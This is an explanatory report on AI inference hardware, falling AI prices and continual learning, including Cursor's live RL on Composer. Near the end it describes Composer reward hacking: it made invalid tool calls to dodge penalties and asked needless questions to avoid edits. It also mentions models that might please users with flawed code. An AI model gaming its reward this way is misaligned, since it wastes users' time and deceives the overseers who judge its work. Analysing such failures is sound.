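Nvidia has also tried to build a chip for prefill alone. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, for prompts of up to a million tokens (NVIDIA, 2025). The chip was to have 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, because prefill doesn't need the bandwidth of HBM (Lockwood, *Rubin CPX*). *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) argued that getting the full benefit of separating prefill from decode requires different hardware for each.

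A few months later, Nvidia had dropped the chip from its plans. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that the company's slides now featured Groq 3, though Groq 3 speeds up decode and CPX was for prefill. Later reports disagree about the chip's future. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, wrote that the idea might return in 2028 with Feynman, the generation after Rubin. According to 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo found that Nvidia had restarted the project and planned to start production in early 2027. But HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported on November 17 that Nvidia had confirmed the cancellation at a conference.

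Nvidia has probably shelved CPX for now. HardverFokusz.hu is a small Hungarian site, but its report is the most recent and refers to a public statement by Nvidia. The version Kuo describes would also make less sense than the original, because its 168 gigabytes of HBM would put it in competition with Nvidia's other chips for the scarcest component.

### What agents change

A chatbot usually answers one question at a time, but an agent works in steps, and before each one it adds the files it has read and the results of the programs it has run to its context. In SemiAnalysis' AgentX test, which replays real sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the median input is 140,000 tokens. In theory, the server could take a median of 99.2% of the input from its cache, which would leave about 1,100 new tokens to process in a typical request.

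Without caching, agents would be much more expensive to run. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,400 tokens at each. A server that reread the whole context at every step would process about 7 million input tokens, while one with a perfect cache would process 140,000.

The cache has to be stored somewhere in the meantime. For the 60-layer model described earlier, a context of 140,000 tokens needs a 17-gigabyte cache. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, room for at most 16 such caches even if the model's weights took up no space. While an agent waits for a program to finish, the server can move its cache to slower memory, but then has to bring the cache back or recalculate it. If the hit rate fell from 99.2% to 95%, a typical request would have 7,000 new tokens, about six times as many.

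This may be why estimates of the prefill workload seem to conflict. Kuo says processing input and building KV caches makes up more than half of the work in running AI models. That share would be surprising if operators achieved the theoretical hit rate, but it is more plausible if they often have to delete caches to make room, or if much of the work comes from new documents that no cache contains.

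Long contexts also slow down decode, because the chip reads the whole KV cache for every token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems at 200 tokens per second per user. Four Nvidia systems could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at that speed with inputs of 8,000 tokens. None of the three systems that SemiAnalysis tried in the agent test could run it that fast.

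Yet agents can be cheap per token. Running the smaller model Qwen3.5 on Nvidia's B300 cost $0.119 per million tokens with the 8,000-token inputs and only $0.019 in the agent test. This is probably because most of the tokens in the agent test came from the cache and needed almost no computation. But an agent uses so many tokens that a whole task can still cost far more than a chatbot's answer, so the cost per token is a poor guide to the cost of running an agent.

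### Hardware announced through 2029

Several new systems should reach data centers in the next three years, though reports of delays and redesigns make some of the dates doubtful:

| System | Expected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Late 2026 | Shipping has begun |
| AMD MI455X in a 72-GPU rack | Second quarter of 2027 | Mass production delayed |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Reportedly scaled down |
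| AMD MI500 | Second half of 2027 | Date based on rumors |
| Nvidia Kyber rack | 2028 | Reportedly a year late |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | Few details known |

Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports Nvidia's claim that a Vera Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell predecessor, at about a tenth of the cost per token. The accuracy of such a figure can depend heavily on the speed at which each user is served. In 2024 Nvidia promised that a Blackwell rack would be up to 30 times as fast as the H100. Patel and colleagues measured up to 98 times the output per GPU, at 116 tokens per second per user. Tokens per dollar improved up to 65-fold at that speed, but only 9.7-fold at 40 tokens per second. The promise was therefore too low for fast service and too high for slower, cheaper service. Nvidia has agreed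 to submit Vera Rubin results to InferenceX, which will show the range of speeds over which the new claim holds.

Problems with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra GPU could make models more expensive to run. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reports that the GPU will join two processor dies instead of four because the four-die version was too hard to manufacture. Nvidia is also considering reducing the memory. If it does, customers may need more GPUs to run a large model, according to Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*. Less memory also leaves less room for KV caches, so batches would be smaller and tokens more expensive.

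Kyber, a new rack design, was supposed to link more of these GPUs. SemiAnalysis found that circuit board problems had delayed it to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Customers also rejected a stopgap design, so Rubin Ultra will probably start in racks of the current type. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but didn't address the Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The delay matters most for large mixture-of-experts models run at moderate speeds, which gained most from the move to 72 linked GPUs.

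AMD could narrow the gap in 2027. Its MI455X rack will be the company's first to link 72 GPUs, though Patel and colleagues expected the first customers to wait until the second quarter. Wccftech places the MI500 in the second half of the year and suggests it could use the next version of HBM before Nvidia does, but this is a rumor.

Nvidia has not publicly named a generation after Feynman. Chips sold in late 2028 can take until mid-2029 to start running, so most tokens people use in 2029 will probably come from Rubin, Rubin Ultra and older hardware.

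## How far will the price of AI fall, and what could slow it?

A job that AI models have only just learned to do in December 2026 will probably cost about a hundredth as much at the end of 2029, and perhaps less than a thousandth. But "the price of AI" can also mean other things, such as total spending on AI, which can rise even as the cost of a given job falls.

### What exactly gets cheaper?

The price per token is what a provider charges for each unit of text. The cost of a benchmark score is the cost of correctly answering a given share of a fixed set of test questions. The cost of a finished task is the cost of producing work that someone can use, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. Total spending is the cost per finished task multiplied by the number of tasks.

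In this invented example, the first three fall while the last one rises:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens needed for a fixed test score | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| Cost of that score | $30 | $3 |
| Tokens per finished task | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of a finished task | $2 | $1 |
| Number of tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Total spending | $2 million | $10 million |

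The test needs fewer tokens in the second year because models have become more concise, but real tasks need more because customers hand over longer jobs. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) calls the rise in spending an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper to use that they spend more in total.

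Anthropic's computing bill shows how large the effect can be. It grew about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. These figures cover training as well as serving customers.

### How fast has the price fallen?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize Epoch AI's main study of falling AI prices. The study uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score on each benchmark, it tracks the lowest price of reaching that score as new models appear. A better model lowers the price of an old score only if it also costs less to run.

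The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). The rate depended even more on how recently a model had first reached the score. The price fell 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) right after that, but 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

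Their best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That drop is far from typical, since a price falling 13-fold a year would fall only about 47-fold in 18 months. The example starts on January 31, 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, but the full o3 came out in April.

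Researchers at MIT arrived at a lower figure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a revised version of a November 2025 paper, collected old token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost fell at a constant score. The result was 5- to 10-fold a year:

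| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The interval for programming is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all. This uncertainty matters because the programming benchmark is the closest of the three to work that companies pay for.

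Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI compared prices per token, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Its data also began earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and included far fewer models per benchmark.

The 13-fold estimate already accounts for token use, so the remaining gap probably has other causes. The MIT data end in November 2025, before the cheapest models of 2026 appeared, and the two studies use different benchmarks. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because 13-fold lies within the MIT interval for mathematics and only just above the one for science. Both studies found that prices fall fastest for high scores that models have recently reached. In the MIT data, the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year,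 compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which analyzes 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, reports a much slower decline. The price of an unchanged model fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for improvements in quality, prices fell about 52%, or roughly 2-fold. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated rate of decline by two thirds.

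| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Posted token prices, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | About 30-fold in the latest year |

The lowest price on offer falls much faster than the typical price. A customer who switches models every few months can get close to the faster rates of decline, while one who stays with the same model pays almost the same price as before.

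### Software, chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also split the decline into three causes: cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition. They began with open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any cloud company can offer them and undercut a rival that charges much more. On science questions, the price of using these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4 and leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better algorithms. Prices across the whole market fell somewhat faster than those of open-weight models, and they attribute the difference to competition.

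| Cause | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Algorithms" here means everything technical other than hardware, including better training data, training small models to imitate large ones (distillation), and serving techniques that reduce computation. The figure for competition is the least reliable because it would also include any technical advances that the makers of closed models kept secret.

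Newer chip data give a similar figure for hardware. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. Like H100-equivalents, this measure ignores memory speed. Still, if the price of a benchmark score falls 13-fold a year and chips contribute a factor of 1.5, software and competition must contribute a factor of nearly 9.

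Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in an earlier analysis that competition can lower prices only until they reach cost. After that, improvements in hardware (1.5-fold a year) and algorithms (3-fold a year) would together lower prices about 4.5-fold a year.

### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol in ten weeks

OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how quickly a new capability can become cheaper. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By mid-November GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score on the company's Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. The dollar costs below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026):

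| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 6 points lower | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | – | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 5 points lower | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1 point lower | $0.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | About equal | About 15% of Astra's |

Cheaper tokens explain most of the saving. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's did, and cached input costs a tenth as much. But the cost of a task depends on more than the list price. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list price as GPT-6 Sol and wrote 10–30% more output, yet it cost 31% less per task, partly because OpenAI had halved the price of cached input.

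The price fell to 15% of its starting level in those ten weeks. If it had fallen by 66% a quarter, the rate Epoch AI found for new scores, it would still have been at about 44%. OpenAI had probably charged a premium for Astra while the model had few rivals at that level.

Despite their equal scores, the two models are not equally good at coding. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about software. GPT-6.1 Sol was already 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A software company would therefore get slightly lower quality for 15% of the cost.

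### A $10 task at the end of 2029

Suppose an AI model first managed some task in December 2026, at a cost of $10. The table shows what the same result would cost later:

| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 13-fold fall a year | $0.77 | $0.06 | $0.005 |
| Constant 5-fold fall a year | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Slowing from 66% to 32% a quarter | $0.26 | $0.03 | $0.006 |

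In the last row, the quarterly price drop shrinks in equal steps over two years and then stays at 32%. This path ends at almost the same price as the constant 13-fold path because the early drop is so steep. If the quarterly drop kept shrinking in the same steps during 2029, the task would still cost less than a cent at the end.

The slowing path applies only to new capabilities. If models had already been able to do the task for two years, its price would start falling at the slower rate, from $10 to about 10 cents at the end of 2029.

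The evidence best supports the slowing path for benchmark scores that models first reached in late 2026. For ordinary work, the 5-fold path is a safer basis for planning. It is close to the 4.5-fold drop that better hardware and algorithms would produce without competition, and it allows for benchmarks overstating progress somewhat. Even if software stopped improving and profit margins stopped shrinking, better chips would still bring the $10 down to about $3.

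### What the benchmarks leave out

The most important objection is that a company's total cost of using AI will fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, as one reader predicted in a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye. A benchmark score includes only the model's own work, but a company also pays for retries, for software that checks results and for the person who approves them.

Once a model is cheap, making it more reliable saves more money than lowering its price further. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $10 and succeeds half the time, and a person earning $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each one. On average the company needs two attempts, so it pays $20 for the AI and $50 for the checking. If the AI becomes 125 times cheaper, the total falls from $70 to about $50. If the AI also succeeds 90% of the time, the total falls to about $28.

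Companies still need people to check AI's work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Programming tasks with good automatic tests need less of this checking, so their full cost should fall faster.

Benchmarks may also overstate how capable cheap models are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle than their scores suggest. Models below a certain size probably can't work well as general agents, however well developers train them.

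### Losses, memory prices and longer answers

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked whether prices are falling because investors pay for part of each answer. Investors' money may make AI cheaper in any one year, but it can't explain most of the trend. OpenAI does spend about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue, but raising its prices 2.1-fold to cover this would undo less than four months of a 13-fold yearly decline. Open-weight models became cheaper too, and a cloud company has little reason to sell someone else's model at a loss.

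Higher memory prices are a bigger problem for the price of chips than for the price of AI as a whole. Based on Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent roughly $200 billion on AI chips in 2025, and memory accounted for perhaps a sixth of that. If memory became five times as expensive and chip designers raised their prices by only the extra cost, chips would cost about 70% more. That would cancel about 16 months of progress in chips' performance per dollar, but only about four months of the decline in the price of AI, if that price falls 5-fold a year.

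The shortage could do more damage by weakening competition. A provider that can sell all its capacity has little reason to pass on savings. So far, some have done so anyway. In September 2026, with memory already scarce, OpenAI set the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna at no more than half those of their predecessors. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company attributed the cuts to better inference and caching.

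Growing token use is a stronger objection. Zhu found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

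Token use doesn't always rise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Customers who are happy with last year's quality also don't have to pay for this year's longer answers. The objection holds for what buyers of the newest models pay, but it doesn't refute the finding that a fixed level of ability becomes cheaper.

### Will thinking time stay expensive?

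The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), argues that AI progress increasingly depends on costs that recur with every use. A developer can improve a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it think longer before it answers. The developer pays for the training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every task.

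Ord compared the gains from more thinking and more RL using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL, so 10 times as much RL improves the score about as much as 3 times as much thinking. OpenAI's later models roughly fit this rule, with o3 needing about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3.

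Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) was cheap at first because developers used so little of it. If RL goes from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, the total training bill rises by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated in November 2025 that leading companies were at or near that point. He concluded that most further gains from this approach would have to come from models thinking for longer.

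In another essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially* (2025), Ord used a chart from METR to estimate what an AI agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. METR is an organization that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour. Agents that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour.

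Ord calls this moderate evidence, and notes that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models. His method probably also overstates the hourly cost, because the chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, and many tasks cost much less.

Replying to Ord in February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that RL improves models largely by making longer thinking useful, and that users pay for that thinking each time they use the model. But it argued that the cost of any particular result falls too fast for this to remain a burden. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the cost of reaching that score still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. In Epoch AI's example, a job that costs $50,000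 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts whose numbers OpenAI had removed, though a later version of one chart supports his reading of the scale. A better training method can also produce much larger gains from the same amount of RL. In one study Epoch AI cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computing.

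Epoch AI has the better argument about any fixed task, and the price declines since February support it. Ord is right about the newest abilities, which will often be too expensive for everyday use when they first appear. Suppose a new model can do a job for ten times what a person would charge. If the cost falls 5-fold a year, the model becomes cheaper than the person after about 17 months. If it falls 13-fold a year, that takes about 11 months. If the starting cost of new abilities also tripled each year relative to human labor, then even with a 5-fold yearly decline, the delay would grow by about eight months each year.

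## How does a deployed model keep learning?

Most AI models don't learn from their conversations, because their weights stay the same between releases. Developers have several ways around this, and any of them can be called "continual learning", even those that never change the model itself. One of the best-documented attempts to train a large model directly on its users' reactions is Cursor's work on its coding model, Composer. In the spring of 2026, Cursor could update Composer's weights every five hours.

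### Five things with one name

| Method | What changes | How often | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | All the weights, often starting from a new base model | Every few months | Most large developers |
| Frequent checkpoints from the developer's own training | The weights of an existing model | Every few weeks or months | Cursor, probably OpenAI |
| RL on live use | The weights that all users share | Every few hours | Cursor |
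| Text memory | Notes that the model reads, while its weights stay fixed | After any task | Many chatbots and agents |
| Weights for one user or task | Usually a small set of extra weights | Whenever enough data has accumulated | Mostly researchers, and a few companies in early trials |

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a typical case of retraining. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company behind the Grok models, started from a larger base model than they had used for Grok 4.6 and trained it longer with RL on tasks that take many hours. Composer 2.5, by contrast, came from further training on the same base model as Composer 2, which Cursor had released only a few months earlier. OpenAI probably produced its three autumn 2026 versions of GPT-6 Sol in a similar way, but version numbers don't reveal how a company trained a model.

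A company can also save usage data and train a later model on it, instead of updating the deployed model live. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from records of developers working with AI agents. A developer's correction to an agent can therefore help train a model released months later.

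Text memory is the quickest method. After a failed attempt, an agent might write a note such as "this customer's tests only run on Linux" and read it before the next task. Composer does something similar within a single task. When its 200,000-token context fills up, it writes a summary of its work and continues from there, so it can work through millions of tokens.

Notes don't always help, though. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that learned from feedback while their weights stayed fixed. On one task, a store of lessons raised Claude Sonnet 5 from one success in four attempts to three, but on another its successes fell from one to none. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that use notes and prompts with several that change the weights. Methods that changed only the prompt adapted quickly to each new set of tasks but did worse on later ones.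 RL was best at learning changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

Developers often adapt a model to one user with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Customers can then share the large model while each uses their own adapter, so the provider keeps much of the saving from batching requests. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) studies small models that accumulate such changes, including how stable each new checkpoint is.

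### From a user's reaction to new weights

Cursor calls its method real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle, which Cursor made public in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science:

1. Developers work with the current checkpoint of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond. Each cycle collects billions of tokens.
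2. The software turns these responses into rewards. An edit that the developer keeps counts in the model's favor, and an annoyed follow-up message counts against it.
3. The trainer calculates how to adjust all the model's weights to earn more reward, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for abilities that have become worse.
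5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version four times a day. Each version needs its own tests because, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, a test report applies only to the exact weights tested.

Training on a company's own records can also make its tests less reliable. An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5 and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage was, but it has removed the copy from the data for later models. If a model has already seen material in a benchmark, the benchmark is less likely to show that a new checkpoint has become worse.

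Cursor goes to this trouble because people are hard to simulate. It can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes their mind. A second AI model can play the user, but its mistakes then become part of the training.

Live training is also inefficient. Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia Capital that the training chips sit idle for long periods until new data arrives. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, but a real user makes each request only once, so methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task, don't work. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad one or produce data for it. Composer therefore learns to reason and use tools in simulation first, and live training only refines it.

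Cursor may no longer run the five-hour cycle. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed its product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). An incident report in outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) shows that Composer 2.5 was still in service on November 5. But the announcements of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 describe RL on tasks the companies built themselves, and neither mentions real-time RL.

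### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a much smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

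0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show it, while one with a 10% chance averages -0.15 and becomes less likely to be shown. Tab doesn't need a separate program to estimate that chance. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, had such a program in 2022, which calculated a score from 11 facts about the situation and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%.

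The trainer uses a result called the policy gradient theorem to turn these rewards into changes to the weights:

slope of the average reward = average of (reward × slope of the log-probability of the action)

The slope shows which way to change each weight. The formula calculates it by averaging over actions chosen by the current model, so if an earlier version chose them, the result is the slope for the wrong model. This is why Cursor wants on-policy data, which comes from the same version it is training.

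Training a model on data from an older version can push a change too far. Suppose a coding model rarely explains its edits. The few users who get an explanation like it, so training makes explanations more common. At some point users start to find them tiresome, but only data from the newer model can show this. A trainer that kept using the old data would keep making explanations more common long after they had stopped helping.

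The corrections used in asynchronous RL reduce this problem but don't remove it. Jackson and colleagues add that users' reactions are so noisy that Composer needs large batches even when all the data is fresh.

### What live training improved

Releasing a new checkpoint of Tab and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, less than half as long as a full Composer cycle. Programmers accept or reject a Tab suggestion almost at once, but can take up to an hour to react to an edit by Composer. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to arrive less often, and Cassano expects the cycle to become even longer. The feedback should also become clearer, because users will judge a finished job rather than a single edit.

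The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers had accepted 250 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 253 of the new model's 790 in the same situations, and rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. So the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, as Cursor intended.

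For Composer, Cursor ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The test used Composer 1.5 and produced smaller gains:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report the number of users or a margin of error. It also doesn't report the starting rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. If users kept 50% of edits before and the change is relative, they now keep about 51%. A test with roughly 30,000 independent edits in each group would usually detect a difference of that size. Cursor collects billions of tokens in every cycle, so the gain is probably not just noise.

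The gain doesn't show that the code was better. Kept edits and dissatisfied messages are also the kinds of signal that Cursor uses as rewards, so the test mainly shows that training improved what it was meant to improve. Developers can keep an edit with a security flaw because they haven't noticed it, and they may send fewer complaints because the model has become more agreeable. A better test would count how many of the edits caused bugs within a month. The results also don't show how many cycles the improvement took, or whether further cycles would add as much.

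### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor has described two cases in which Composer learned to earn more reward without doing better work.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, since it seemed to contain nothing worth learning. This let Composer avoid a penalty by making an invalid call. If a success earned 1 point and a failure lost 1 point, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would lose 0.6 points on average. An invalid call would lose nothing, because the example never reached the trainer. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

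In the other case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were useful, because requests can be ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized. It hasn't published the new formula.

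In both cases, Cursor's engineers made a reasonable choice that caused problems only because the model was training against it. The mistake with broken calls was in the data pipeline rather than the reward. Live training involves a lot of software like this pipeline, and a gap in any part of it can change what the model learns.

### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when they aren't getting what they need, so each attempt to cheat helps developers find a flaw in the training.

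The two cases support the claim about risk better than the claim about detection. Needless questions presumably annoyed users, but the training still encouraged more of them. Cursor's engineers found the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, which they could also have done in a simulation. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, earning more of it must make the model better. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

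Training on live use has some advantages. Composer had learned some tricks that work only in an artificial environment, and such tricks are useless when the model trains on real work. Users also do many things that engineers wouldn't think to test, and these can expose strange behavior early. Because each cycle changes the model only a little, an unwanted behavior may show up as a trend before it becomes severe.

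How well users catch cheating in live training depends on whether they can see the problem. They will soon notice an assistant that keeps asking questions. They are much less likely to notice one that writes code with a hidden flaw or agrees with a bad plan, and they may even reward it. Live training therefore makes cheating easier to catch when it quickly annoys users, and possibly harder to catch when it pleases them. Failed attempts in live training also waste customers' time, while those in a simulation waste only computing time.

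### Continual learning as a service

Few companies have as much data as Cursor. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a system for learning from much less. A company connects its agent to the system by changing one line of code, and the agent then improves as people use it.

One machine runs the model and stores each interaction and its reward in a replay buffer. A second machine repeatedly trains a LoRA adapter on random examples from the buffer. Each example stays there for a set number of updates, so the second machine can train on it several times. The first machine loads the new adapter without stopping.

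Fallah and colleagues tested the system with an eight-billion-weight model on two H100 chips. The model had to follow a set of complicated rules while another AI model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing its approach as the defender improved. Without any learning, the defender kept to the rules 27.2% of the time. It then worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and Fallah and colleagues tested it after each group:

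| Method | Groups not yet seen | All groups, after training | Points lost on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, fixed weights | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ (RL) | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO (RL) | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The headline result of 75.2% came after the model had trained on all 100 scenarios. The 61.2% on new groups is a better measure of what it had learned, and is more than twice the 28.3% from putting examples in the prompt. That comparison may overstate CLaaS's advantage, because a small model can struggle to use a long prompt, and this one did slightly worse with the added examples than with no learning at all.

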